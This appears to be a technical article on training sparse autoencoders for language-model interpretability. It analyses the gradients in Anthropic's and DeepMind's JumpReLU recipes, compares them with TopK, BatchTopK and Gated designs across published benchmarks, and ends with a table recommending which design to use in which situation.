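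### Which gradient reaches the encoder

Conerly and colleagues write that gradient flows through the straight-through estimator to all parameters, not just the thresholds. But the derivative they give for JumpReLU with respect to its pre-activation is the ordinary one, 1 above the threshold and 0 below it, with no term for the jump.

The formula and the sentence are compatible if the sentence refers to the slope of tanh. Whenever a latent fires, that slope passes a sparsity gradient to its encoder row, bias and decoder direction by the ordinary rules of differentiation. An L0 penalty is flat, so it has no such route. The other possible reading adds a jump term to the printed derivative:

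(θ/ε) · K((z − θ)/ε)

This would supply much of the encoder gradient that threshold-only training omits.

With the ordinary derivative, the penalty acts on the encoder only through latents that are already firing, and its effect fades quickly as they get stronger. At g = 2, the slope of tanh(4g) is about two millionths. The jump term also gives the encoder a gradient from tokens just below the threshold, at any strength.

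*Sparse but Wrong* follows the Anthropic recipe for its JumpReLU SAEs and trains its toy models with SAELens. It too gives a pseudo-derivative only for the threshold, although it describes gradients as also flowing to the rest of the model. The ordinary derivative is therefore the better default for reproducing the recipe. The SAELens manual from Decode Research lists an option for the tanh loss but doesn't show the backward pass. A direct test is to turn off the pre-act loss, set one latent's pre-activation just below its threshold, and differentiate the full loss with respect to that latent's encoder bias. The result is zero with the ordinary derivative and usually non-zero with the jump term.

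### What the thresholds are charged

A threshold's gradient should reflect the sparsity penalty on a latent that barely fires, which is λ·tanh(4θ) for a direction of length one. The printed formulas give a different expression.

Backpropagation multiplies JumpReLU's substitute derivative by the slope of the loss at the latent's current output. The output is 0 just below the threshold and about θ just above it, so in a narrow window the gradient uses θ times the average of the slopes at those two points. For squared error, whose slope is linear, this exactly matches the change in loss between the two points. But tanh bends sharply between 0 and θ, so averaging its slopes at the two ends gives a poor estimate of how much it rises.

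The direction of the error depends on whether the code keeps the absolute value in the published penalty's |f|. PyTorch gives the absolute value a slope of zero at zero, so keeping it removes the contribution from every token below the threshold. A programmer might reasonably drop it, since f is never negative.

| θ | Actual price of a borderline firing | Price in the gradient, without the absolute value | Price in the gradient, with it |
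|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.38λ | 0.37λ | 0.17λ |
| 0.5 | 0.96λ | 1.07λ | 0.07λ |
| 1 | 1.00λ | 2.00λ | 0.003λ |
| 4 | 1.00λ | 8.00λ | practically 0 |

The sparsity pressure on a threshold keeps growing as the threshold rises if the absolute value is left out. With the absolute value, the pressure almost disappears once θ passes 1, and nearly all that moves the threshold is the reconstruction error. Anthropic's wide window blurs these figures but doesn't remove the difference. Two implementations could therefore calculate identical losses but train quite different thresholds.

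The two versions differ when a pre-activation is just below the threshold. For a direction of length one, the derivative of the tanh term alone with respect to θ is then −4λθ/ε without the absolute value and zero with it. DeepMind's L0 term doesn't have this problem, because its step function has its own substitute derivative and each active latent adds λ to the loss at every θ.

The derivative that Conerly and colleagues print for t, the logarithm of the threshold θ, is also missing a factor of exp(t). They give −exp(t)/ε, which is the correct derivative for θ, but the chain rule gives −exp(2t)/ε for t. The error is probably harmless, because it rescales nearly all of a threshold's gradient and Adam cancels most of that rescaling.

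### Keeping latents alive

A dead latent almost never fires. In the 2024 JumpReLU paper, a latent is dead if it fires on fewer than one token in ten million. It takes up a place in the dictionary without helping the reconstruction. It also has trouble recovering, because its only reconstruction gradient comes through its threshold, from tokens inside the window.

The pre-act loss provides a gradient even to latents whose pre-activations are far outside the window. On every token where a latent is inactive, the loss penalizes the distance between its pre-activation and its threshold, which pushes the pre-activation up and the threshold down. Conerly and colleagues found this loss extremely helpful in reducing dead latents, though they give no figures.

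The pre-act loss coefficient is tiny because most latents are inactive on nearly every token. In an SAE with 131,072 latents and an L0 of 100, the average latent fires on about one token in 1,300. At λ = 20, that latent adds about 0.015 per token to the sparsity penalty. If its direction has length one and its pre-activation is usually three units below its threshold, it adds only about 0.000009 per token to the pre-act loss.

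For a dead latent, though, there may be no other gradient. Adam divides by the gradient's recent size, so even a small gradient can raise the encoder bias at close to the full learning rate, or about one unit in 5,000 steps. This works only while the gradient stays well above the constant in Adam's denominator (10⁻⁸ by default in PyTorch). Gradient clipping scales all gradients down by the same factor, so in a run with very large total gradients, it could bring this one too close to that constant and weaken the revival. Logging the gradient norm before clipping would show whether that is a risk.

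Taken literally, the published pre-act formula would only lower a silent latent's threshold and shorten its decoder direction, without raising its pre-activation. The formula subtracts the latent's output f from the threshold, and a silent latent's output is zero whatever its pre-activation, so with the ordinary derivative no gradient would reach the encoder. *Sparse but Wrong* writes the formula with the pre-activation in place of f, which also fits the name, so Anthropic very likely meant that version.

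The two descriptions also differ on which latents the loss covers. Conerly and colleagues apply it whenever a latent is inactive. *Sparse but Wrong* describes a penalty on dead latents, although its formula sums over all latents. The difference affects how large λ_P can be, since a loss restricted to dead latents can be much stronger without disturbing the others.

The gradient that raises a dead latent's pre-activations moves its encoder row along the average activation, which isn't specific to any feature. The latent can learn a useful direction from the reconstruction error only once it fires. The Kempner Institute's documentation describes a similar remedy, which subtracts from the loss the average pre-activation of latents that never fired in the current batch. The BatchTopK SAEs in *Sparse but Wrong* use a more informative remedy, which trains a group of dead latents to reconstruct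 the error left by the active ones. Each latent in the group therefore gets a gradient towards something the dictionary is missing.

### The starting point

Conerly and colleagues think the initial encoder biases are important for avoiding dead latents. They pass a sample of the data through the encoder and set the biases so that every latent starts out firing on a fraction 10,000/m of the sample, where m is the number of latents.

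The formulas define t as the logarithm of the threshold. If the published starting value t = 0.1 follows that definition, the threshold starts at about 1.1. The SAELens example for the Anthropic loss sets the threshold itself to 0.1, so following the printed formulas there requires entering about 1.1 instead.

The size of the first reconstruction gives some support to the SAELens value. These estimates are for an SAE with 131,072 latents, 3,584-dimensional activations and the published initial weights, and they assume roughly normal pre-activations. With θ = 1.1, the 10,000 active latents overshoot, and the squared error is about seven times that of an all-zero output. With θ = 0.1, they reconstruct about a third of the activation, and the error is about half the all-zero error. The overshoot would be milder in a model with wider activations, so we can't tell from this which value Anthropic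 used.

The window supports the higher value. So do the SynthSAEBench runs, where a higher starting value combined with longer initial decoder vectors left fewer latents dead. Trying 0.1, 0.5 and 1.1 in short runs seems wiser than relying on either reading.

### What the recipe achieves

Anthropic has not published an ablation, so most of the public evidence comes from David Chanin and his colleagues. Chanin reports that L0 responds promptly when the sparsity coefficient changes, much as it does in an SAE with an L1 penalty, but unlike with DeepMind's method. He also reports that training doesn't need a huge number of tokens and that the method works on toy models.

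Part of the extra speed comes from the settings. At Anthropic's learning rate of 2×10⁻⁴, a steady gradient can quadruple a threshold in about 7,000 steps, compared with about 20,000 at DeepMind's rate. Anthropic's thresholds also start closer to the sizes at which latents usefully fire. Neither advantage requires a sparsity gradient for the encoder, so the faster training isn't clear evidence that this gradient helps.

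*Sparse but Wrong* also credits Anthropic's training method for keeping L0 near its true value in the 50-feature toy model. But Chanin says SAEs with an L1 penalty settle on the true value far more consistently, so the behaviour isn't unique to the tanh penalty or to how its gradient spreads.

The main result on a language model is a sparse probing comparison at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, where JumpReLU SAEs did much better than BatchTopK SAEs at high L0. The classifiers could use 16 latents. The plot extends to an L0 of about 3,000, with F1 scores from roughly 0.78 to 0.84.

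These runs didn't follow the recipe exactly. The researchers raised λ over only the first 100 million tokens, because they didn't want the penalty to change through most of training, and they left out the learning-rate decay. The recipe evidently works with both changes, but these runs didn't test raising λ until the end of training.

A more serious limit is that the comparison is with BatchTopK rather than DeepMind's recipe. *Sparse but Wrong* suggests that JumpReLU does better because each latent has its own threshold and because the thresholds can adjust together with the rest of the network. DeepMind's recipe also learns a threshold for each latent, so if per-latent thresholds are the main reason, a well-trained DeepMind SAE should do just as well. Nobody has published that comparison.

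The paper's appendix examines the trained parameters for signs of the second reason. The encoder biases of BatchTopK SAEs varied more widely and fell more sharply, as if compensating for a cutoff that gets no gradient. The JumpReLU thresholds were much lower than the BatchTopK cutoff and varied more between latents as L0 rose. The extra variation is consistent with each latent having its own learned cutoff. The difference in level is harder to interpret, because BatchTopK decoder directions had length 1 while Anthropic's recipe lets the lengths vary. A latent with a direction of length 5 and a threshold of 0.2 cuts off contributions at the same size as one with length 1 and a threshold of 1. Multiplying each threshold by its direction's length would make the comparison fair.

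### Why DeepMind found the opposite

DeepMind's team tried substitute derivatives for the other parameters in 2024 and got worse results than when it used them only for the threshold. Neither DeepMind nor Anthropic gave figures, so the disagreement rests on two brief reports from different setups. *ProLU* had defined synthetic gradients for both inputs of its thresholded activation before either group tried the idea.

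DeepMind and Anthropic may have tested different ways of sending a sparsity gradient to the encoder, so both reports could be right. Under an L0 penalty, only a jump term can send that gradient, so DeepMind presumably added one. If Anthropic used the derivative it printed, its encoder gets the gradient through the slope of tanh, without a jump term.

Bandwidth could explain the difference even if both groups used a jump term. With DeepMind's ε = 0.001 and λ = 6×10⁻⁴, each borderline token would contribute a gradient of about 0.6 to the pre-activation, upwards or downwards. The ordinary reconstruction gradient on an active latent is probably nearer 0.02, if the SAE leaves a quarter of the variance unexplained and the error points in a random direction. A common latent has only about two borderline tokens per batch, so its encoder row would be pushed sharply towards or away from individual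 activations. A threshold can still be trained with such noise because it is one number that moves slowly, but an encoder row has 3,584 entries, and its direction determines what the latent detects.

At Anthropic's settings, converted to the same scale, each borderline token would contribute about 0.17, and hundreds of times as many tokens would fall in the window. Momentum would smooth the result further. So the jump term might work with a wide window but fail with a narrow one.

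A small experiment could settle much of this by training SAEs at one site to the same L0 with every combination of penalty (L0 count or tanh), jump term (with or without) and bandwidth (about 0.001 or 0.03 on the unit scale). All eight combinations should use the same initialisation, learning rate and treatment of dead latents, since the published recipes differ in all three.

### When to use which recipe

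Anthropic's recipe is the better first choice for a toy model or a language-model run shorter than the two billion tokens that DeepMind's loss seems to need. Decode Research calls the tanh version a bit easier to train, though with more settings to choose. The Gemma 2 2B results also favour Anthropic's recipe over BatchTopK at L0 values in the hundreds.

DeepMind's recipe is the better choice for a long training run whose results must be comparable with Gemma Scope, or for further training of a Gemma Scope SAE. It also suits work on the sparsity penalty, because λ is exactly the amount each active latent adds to the loss and the threshold gradient has a clear derivation. A frequency penalty can be added to this recipe without further changes, but nobody seems to have published a frequency penalty for the tanh loss.

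Anyone starting with Anthropic's recipe should run the gradient tests before sweeping λ, since the results of a sweep on one implementation may not carry over to another. If the tests pass but reconstructions are still too short, the likely cause is an activation scale that doesn't match c = 4.

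## Choosing between JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK and Gated autoencoders

Both JumpReLU recipes learn a cutoff for each latent by gradient descent. TopK, BatchTopK and Gated SAEs set their cutoffs in other ways, and some of them are easier to train. The trained encoders are similar, so the choice depends mostly on how demanding each is to train and on fairly small differences in measured quality.

### Four rules on the same numbers

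This example uses an SAE with five latents and a batch of two tokens, the first with many features and the second with few. The table gives the pre-activations and learned JumpReLU thresholds.

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Token 2 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Threshold | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Every design below has an average L0 of 2 on this batch.

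| Design | Rule | Fires on token 1 | Fires on token 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | Above the latent's own threshold | A, B, C | D |
| TopK, k = 2 | Two largest on each token | A, B | B, D |
| BatchTopK, k = 2 | Four largest in the batch | A, B, C | B |
| Gated | Latent's own gate is open | A, B, C | D |

TopK drops C on token 1, although its pre-activation is 0.60, and keeps two much weaker latents on token 2. BatchTopK avoids this by keeping three latents on token 1 and only one on token 2. But it still compares latents by size alone, so on token 2 it keeps B at 0.35 and drops D at 0.30. JumpReLU drops B and keeps D, because B's threshold is 0.50 and D's is 0.20. This is better if weak values of B are mostly interference and D's feature is weak but reliable.

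During training, which latents BatchTopK keeps active for a token also depends on the other tokens in the batch. If another simple token replaced token 1, D could fire on token 2.

The Gated row assumes gates that open at the same values as the JumpReLU thresholds.

### A Gated SAE computes a JumpReLU

In the usual Gated SAE, both paths start from the same projection p = w·x, where w is the latent's encoder row. They then compute

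gate = p + b_gate

m = s·p + b_mag

where s is a positive learned scale. The latent outputs m if both the gate and m are positive, and zero otherwise. Solving the second equation for p and substituting it into the first shows that the gate is positive exactly when m exceeds

θ = b_mag − s·b_gate

The latent is a JumpReLU with encoder row s·w, bias b_mag and threshold θ. With s = 1.2, b_gate = −0.5 and b_mag = −0.1, θ is 0.5. If θ is negative, only the requirement that m be positive has an effect, so the latent is a plain ReLU.

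The difference is in the loss. Rajamanoharan and colleagues write the original Gated loss as

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ ReLU(gate) + ‖x − x̂_gate‖²

where x̂_gate is the reconstruction that a frozen copy of the decoder produces from the gates' own positive values. The gate's on-off step passes no gradient back, so its bias learns only from the last two terms. Together those two terms are the loss of a plain L1 SAE that uses the gate as its encoder. A Gated SAE therefore still lets an L1 penalty choose which latents fire, and then estimates their sizes without the penalty. JumpReLU chooses them by comparing the error that a borderline firing removes with λ, which may be why it reconstructs better at the same L0.

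Training a Gated SAE also takes a second pass through the decoder, which isn't needed once the SAE is trained. After the conversion above, software that runs JumpReLU SAEs can run the trained Gated SAE.

### Running BatchTopK one token at a time

A trained SAE's latents for a token shouldn't depend on the other tokens in the batch. The standard fix for BatchTopK is to record the smallest pre-activation it keeps in each of many batches, then use the average as the threshold for every latent. This makes the SAE a JumpReLU SAE with one shared threshold. Its average L0 should be near k on text like the training data but can differ on other text, so L0 is worth measuring again there.

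The same conversion is less exact for TopK. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (Yin, Townsend and colleagues, 2026) describes public TopK SAEs that come with a threshold equal to the k-th largest pre-activation, averaged over tokens. Using this threshold keeps the mean L0 about the same, but the number of active latents then varies from token to token.

A JumpReLU SAE with a learned threshold per latent can be rewritten to use a single shared threshold, so sharing a threshold is less crude than it sounds. If a latent has threshold θ, dividing its encoder row, bias and threshold by θ and multiplying its decoder direction by θ sets the threshold to 1 without changing the reconstruction. Yin and colleagues use essentially this rescaling to give every latent the same activation function.

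BatchTopK uses one threshold for all latents, and its decoder directions have length one, so no latent can add a contribution shorter than the threshold. It therefore always drops a feature like D's, however reliable the feature's weak activations are. Training can compensate only by changing the encoder, for example by raising D's bias, which makes its output too large.

### The 2024 comparison

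The main evidence for JumpReLU is still the test its designers published with it. Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained JumpReLU, Gated and TopK SAEs on activations from the base version of Gemma 2 9B, using the residual stream, MLP output and attention output at layers 9, 20 and 31. Each SAE had 131,000 latents and was trained on 8 billion tokens. For each design, they varied λ or k and plotted delta LM loss against L0.

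JumpReLU had a lower delta LM loss than Gated SAEs at any given L0, and it matched TopK or did slightly better. This broadly held at all three kinds of site.

The baselines were reasonably strong. The TopK SAEs used AuxK, an auxiliary loss that revives dead latents. The Gated SAEs were trained either with the original loss or with one that weights the L1 penalty by the length of each decoder direction. The second loss gave about the same trade-off between L0 and reconstruction as the first, but didn't need resampling, which periodically gives dead latents new starting values.

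The designs differed more in their share of dead latents than in reconstruction quality. The original Gated loss left about 40% of latents dead at layer 20, even with resampling. JumpReLU and TopK had few dead latents at every layer tested, and JumpReLU achieved this without an auxiliary loss.

The comparison is limited to one language model, and the team that ran it had designed both JumpReLU and the Gated SAE. The team mentions similar preliminary results on the Pythia models but didn't publish them. They trained all the designs without momentum, partly because this slightly helped JumpReLU, which could affect the comparison with TopK because JumpReLU's lead there is slight. The comparison doesn't include BatchTopK, which many practitioners now use, because it didn't exist yet.

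### Are the latents easier to understand?

Rajamanoharan and colleagues also asked five people to judge whether latents seemed to represent a single concept. For each design, site and layer, they chose the SAEs with an L0 closest to 20, 75 and 150, which gave 81 SAEs. Each rater saw one latent from every SAE, in random order and without knowing the SAE's design, and answered yes, maybe or no.

The 405 ratings showed similar distributions for all three designs, but each design had only 135 ratings. If about half the answers in each group were "yes", a difference of less than roughly 12 percentage points could easily be chance. The study therefore rules out a large loss of interpretability from using JumpReLU, but it couldn't have detected a small one.

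The automated study was much larger, covering 154 SAEs with 1,000 latents from each. For each latent, Google's Gemini Flash model wrote an explanation from texts and activation values, then used the explanation to predict the activations without seeing them. The mean correlation between predicted and true values was lowest for Gated SAEs, slightly higher for JumpReLU and slightly higher again for TopK. Scores varied far more within each design than the averages did between designs.

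Gemini made its predictions on the same texts it had used to write the explanations. Latents from a randomly initialized JumpReLU SAE scored much worse, but their average was still clearly above zero. There are too few high-frequency latents to affect an average over randomly chosen latents.

### BatchTopK and JumpReLU tie

Bussmann, Leask and Nanda introduced BatchTopK in December 2024. They reported that it reconstructed activations better than TopK and about as well as JumpReLU, while letting the user set the average L0 directly.

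A later test by a different group supports the tie. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained both designs at three sites with an L0 of 160, using 500 million tokens and three random seeds. The SAEs had 73,728 latents for Gemma 2 2B and 131,072 for Llama 3 8B.

| Site | Measure | JumpReLU | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 | Variance explained | 0.852 | 0.852 |
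| | Probing, one latent | 0.704 ± 0.031 | 0.721 ± 0.026 |
| | Causal editing | 0.722 ± 0.046 | 0.720 ± 0.049 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 19 | Variance explained | 0.887 | 0.887 |
| | Probing, one latent | 0.813 ± 0.028 | 0.806 ± 0.032 |
| | Causal editing | 0.511 ± 0.012 | 0.512 ± 0.011 |
| Llama 3 8B, layer 16 | Variance explained | 0.805 | 0.805 |
| | Probing, one latent | 0.798 ± 0.034 | 0.766 ± 0.039 |
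| | Causal editing | 0.527 ± 0.012 | 0.533 ± 0.015 |

The probing score is the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the latent most related to a concept. The editing test swaps latent values between words such as "Paris" and "Tokyo" and checks whether this changes the intended fact, such as the country, without changing others, such as the language. No difference in these scores is larger than the variation between seeds.

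SynthSAEBench reached the same conclusion on synthetic data. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained JumpReLU and BatchTopK autoencoders with 4,096 latents on 200 million samples, using five seeds at each L0. For JumpReLU, they used DeepMind's training procedure after tuning the bandwidth and starting threshold for this data. The two designs had nearly identical F1 scores at an L0 of 20 and 25, and were also very close on variance explained and on how well their decoder directions matched the true features.

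Changing the loss made a larger difference. SAEs that combined BatchTopK with a Matryoshka loss had the best F1 scores and the best match to the true features, although they reconstructed poorly. Matching pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time and subtract each one's contribution before choosing the next, reconstructed best but recovered the features poorly. When the feature directions overlapped more, matching pursuit SAEs explained more variance, but their latents got worse. Reconstruction scores can therefore mislead for reasons other than an L0 that is too low.

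### TopK wins some tests and loses others

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues released SAEBench, a set of pretrained SAEs and tests, in 2025. Yin and colleagues scored its ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK SAEs on two language models. According to Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, SAEBench's JumpReLU SAEs follow DeepMind's procedure. These SAEs were trained on about 500 million tokens, a sixteenth as many as in the 2024 comparison.

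The JumpReLU and TopK SAEs in each pair have different L0 values, such as 355 and 320, so their raw errors aren't directly comparable. The next table gives JumpReLU's squared reconstruction error relative to TopK's at the same L0, with TopK's error estimated by interpolating between neighbouring TopK SAEs. A negative number means that JumpReLU had the lower error.

| Model and layer | Latents | L0 near 80 | L0 near 320 | Live latents near L0 80, JumpReLU / TopK |
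|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 | 4,096 | −2% | −7% | 100% / 100% |
| | 16,384 | 0% | −5% | 90% / 99% |
| | 65,536 | +2% | −1% | 67% / 90% |
| Pythia-160m, layer 8 | 4,096 | +1% | +6% | 88% / 100% |
| | 16,384 | +9% | +12% | 51% / 99% |
| | 65,536 | +15% | +20% | 24% / 80% |

As the dictionary got wider, JumpReLU did relatively worse and a smaller share of its latents were live, meaning that they fired at least once on about 4 million tokens. With 65,536 latents on Pythia, three quarters of the JumpReLU dictionary was effectively unused.

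This contradicts the claim that JumpReLU has few dead latents without help, at least for short runs on a small model. The likely causes are the short training and the lack of an auxiliary loss, but no published experiment separates them. Yin and colleagues fine-tuned these SAEs with a loss that revives dead latents. On Pythia, this raised the share of live latents in one 4,096-latent SAE from 81% to nearly 100%, but its error barely changed. In wider dictionaries, the share of live latents hardly changed, so we don't know whether a fully live JumpReLU dictionary would match TopK at those widths.

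The results on synthetic data favour TopK more strongly, but they depend on the set-up. Korznikov and colleagues generated activations from 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active at a time. When feature frequencies varied widely, TopK, JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs all explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others only 7% to 9%. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% and the others almost none.

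The researchers attribute TopK's success to its hard limit on the number of active latents per token, which leaves training less room to find other solutions. However, the features in this model are extremely crowded. By a rough estimate, the cosine similarity between a feature and its nearest neighbour is 0.35 to 0.4, compared with about 0.15 in SynthSAEBench.

Korznikov and colleagues also ran the same designs and settings on SynthSAEBench. With an L0 of 20, the average similarity between a true feature and its closest latent was 0.64 for TopK, 0.44 for JumpReLU, 0.32 for BatchTopK and 0.31 for Matryoshka. With an L0 of 100, TopK reached 0.83, and JumpReLU and BatchTopK reached about 0.5. Matryoshka came last again, although it came first in the benchmark's own tests. Those tests used different measures, and the benchmark's designers had tuned their settings for this data. Because the ranking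 reverses with the settings, it isn't a good basis for choosing a design.

The same paper found that TopK SAEs with partly random weights scored about as well on real activations as fully trained ones, and argues from this that TopK's advantage doesn't carry over to real activations. But the paper's main argument is that these scores can't detect whether an SAE has found real features, so they can't show that TopK has lost its advantage in finding them.

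### How much is left to gain from the activation function

Yin and colleagues also replaced the activation function of already trained SAEs with a ratio of two polynomials, then trained its coefficients along with the other weights. This is a useful test of whether JumpReLU has the right shape, because the new function can take many other shapes.

Fine-tuning a ReLU SAE on Pythia with an L0 of 122 while also training its activation function reduced the error by 35%. The same fine-tuning with the activation function fixed reduced it by only 2%, so nearly all the improvement came from the new function. Training had turned the ReLU into a smooth version of a jump near zero.

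A JumpReLU SAE on the same model improved by about 2%, and a TopK SAE by about 5%. On Gemma 2 2B, the new function lowered the error of 27 of the 36 JumpReLU and TopK SAEs, mostly by very little, and raised it for seven. The paper proves that larger gains over JumpReLU are possible under certain assumptions, but based on these measurements, a jump seems to provide most of the benefit available from an activation function. Switching from ReLU to any of the four designs matters much more than which of the four is used.

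The next table collects the comparisons by training recipe.

| Test | JumpReLU recipe | Compared with | Result for JumpReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rajamanoharan and colleagues, Gemma 2 9B | DeepMind, 8 billion tokens | Gated | Leads |
| | | TopK | Ties or leads slightly |
| SAEBench SAEs, Gemma 2 2B | DeepMind, about 500 million tokens | TopK | Leads in narrower dictionaries at high L0, otherwise about ties |
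| SAEBench SAEs, Pythia-160m | DeepMind, about 500 million tokens | TopK | Mostly loses, with many dead latents |
| Korznikov and colleagues, three sites | Open-source library, 500 million tokens | BatchTopK | Ties |
| SynthSAEBench, designers' runs | DeepMind, tuned for the data | BatchTopK | Ties |
| SynthSAEBench, Korznikov and colleagues | Settings from another synthetic test | TopK | Loses clearly |
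| "Sparse but Wrong", Gemma 2 2B | Anthropic, 1 billion tokens | BatchTopK | Leads on probing at high L0 |

### What each design costs to train

JumpReLU's simplest advantage is that it never has to rank latents, though this saves less computation than one might expect. Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained their TopK SAEs with an approximate ranking algorithm that was much faster than an exact one and gave similar results. For Gemma 2 9B, computing a single pre-activation takes 3,584 multiplications, so ranking adds little arithmetic. Ranking matters more when the latents are split across chips that have to exchange data. After training, a BatchTopK SAE with a fixed threshold doesn't rank latents either.

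TopK and BatchTopK SAEs take less work to train to a chosen L0. Three runs are enough to get SAEs with L0s of 50, 100 and 200. With a linear JumpReLU penalty, the first three values of λ will probably miss those targets, and each further attempt requires another full run. Among SAEBench's widest Pythia dictionaries, the JumpReLU SAE grouped with the TopK SAE at an L0 of 160 had an L0 of 125, a large enough difference to make a direct comparison of their errors unreliable.

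An automatic controller can remove most of this extra work. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's controller changes the sparsity coefficient by at most 0.03% per step, so doubling it takes at least 2,300 steps. When L0 is already moving towards the target, the controller changes the coefficient a hundred times more slowly to avoid overshooting. These settings worked on synthetic data with a wide bandwidth, but DeepMind's narrow bandwidth would probably need a slower controller.

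The number of tokens needed is harder to compare. In tests by Korznikov and colleagues, JumpReLU tied with BatchTopK after 500 million tokens, while Decode Research advises at least 2 billion for DeepMind's loss. However, those tests used a learning rate nearly three times DeepMind's, and the SAEBench results on Pythia show that a short run can leave latents dead in a wide dictionary. Someone with a small budget can try a short JumpReLU run, but should check the share of live latents before trusting it.

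TopK and BatchTopK need an auxiliary loss to limit dead latents, and it doesn't always work. On SynthSAEBench, BatchTopK SAEs developed more dead latents when L0 fell to 15, and Matryoshka SAEs developed many more. Most of these latents still fired occasionally, but far too rarely to be useful. DeepMind's JumpReLU recipe doesn't need this loss, but the user has to set a bandwidth and a starting threshold.

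Training an SAE with BatchTopK and then converting it to a JumpReLU combines some of the advantages of both methods. The user sets L0 directly, and the finished SAE treats each token separately. Gemma Scope 2 uses this conversion for its multi-layer models. The converted SAE has one threshold shared by all latents, but further training with the L0 loss could let each latent's threshold move from that value. This is untested, but it would also avoid the slow rise of thresholds from a starting value of 0.001.

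### Keeping the choice in proportion

For some tasks, none of these designs is the best tool. In the March 2025 notes that introduced the frequency penalty, Smith and colleagues tested SAEs on detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. Linear classifiers trained on the raw activations generalised better to new kinds of prompt than classifiers that used SAE latents. The DeepMind team then deprioritised SAE research but still released Gemma Scope 2 that December. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso cite a 2025 study by Kantamneni and colleagues in which SAEs also did worse than logistic regression.

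Better reconstruction doesn't necessarily help with such tasks. When Yin and colleagues fine-tuned a ReLU SAE on Pythia with their trainable function, its reconstruction error fell by about 35%, but the average accuracy of classifiers using all its latents only rose from 93.69% to 93.71%. This suggests that a lead of a few per cent in reconstruction won't matter for classification. It doesn't show that the individual latents stayed equally good, because a classifier that uses every latent can make up for badly divided features.

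Comparing SAE quality also requires knowing how a poor SAE would score. As baselines, Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs with random parts. One version kept the decoder directions frozen at their random starting values, and another did the same with the encoder rows. A third, called soft-frozen, let the decoder directions move but kept each one's cosine similarity with its random start at 0.8 or higher. The table shows the JumpReLU results at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B.

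| Version | Variance explained | Probing, one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.704 | 0.722 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.789 | 0.672 | 0.739 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.578 | 0.694 | 0.551 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.609 | 0.635 | 0.623 |

Automated interpretability scores were also close, at 0.88 for a soft-frozen BatchTopK SAE and 0.90 for a fully trained one. The researchers conclude that the usual tests aren't enough to show that an SAE has found meaningful features. Shi and colleagues say the soft-frozen directions barely move from their starting points, and add that a network may not use a feature even if a description fits it well.

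"Barely moving" understates how far a direction can move with a cosine limit of 0.8. A unit vector that meets this limit can still have a cosine of 0.6 with almost any feature. Two random directions in Gemma 2 2B typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so 0.6 leaves plenty of room to learn. The paper correctly calculates that a random direction will practically never start with a cosine of 0.8 or more to a given feature, but this doesn't rule out such a partial match. In both versions with a restricted decoder, the encoder can also learn when each latent should fire, which is what probing and automated explanations measure.

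The fully trained SAEs explained significantly more variance than the random versions in all 30 comparisons, and did significantly better in 21 on probing and 20 on editing. With three seeds, the lack of a significant difference in the remaining cases isn't good evidence that the two perform equally well.

On probing, the gap between a trained JumpReLU SAE and its soft-frozen version was 0.03, as large as the biggest gap between JumpReLU and BatchTopK. If a test barely separates a trained SAE from a weakened one, a similar lead for one design over another is weak evidence that the design is better. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also point out that SAEBench scores vary a lot between runs, and that separating similar designs would take more seeds than most groups can afford to run on a language model.

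### Which design to use

| Situation | Choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| First SAE on a new model, or a short run | BatchTopK, converted to a shared threshold | Sets the average L0 directly and ties with JumpReLU in most tests |
| Exactly the same L0 on every token, for speed or for a controlled experiment | TopK | The only design that guarantees it |
| Wide dictionary on a small model | TopK or BatchTopK with an auxiliary loss | JumpReLU left many latents dead in SAEBench's Pythia runs |
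| Long run, or results to compare with Gemma Scope | JumpReLU with DeepMind's recipe | Matched or slightly beat TopK after 8 billion tokens |
| Probing with an L0 in the hundreds | JumpReLU with Anthropic's recipe | Lost less accuracy than BatchTopK at high L0 |
| Few high-frequency latents | JumpReLU with a frequency penalty, or Gated with the length-weighted penalty | The first keeps most of JumpReLU's lead in reconstruction |
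| Clean individual latents matter more than reconstruction | BatchTopK with a Matryoshka loss | Best latents in SynthSAEBench's own tests, but needs a check for dead latents |
| Finished ReLU SAE, with no budget to retrain | Fine-tune it with a trainable activation function | Large drop in error for under 25 minutes per run on one consumer GPU |
| Detecting a known concept, with labelled examples | Linear probe on the raw activations | Beat SAE latents in DeepMind's test and is far cheaper |
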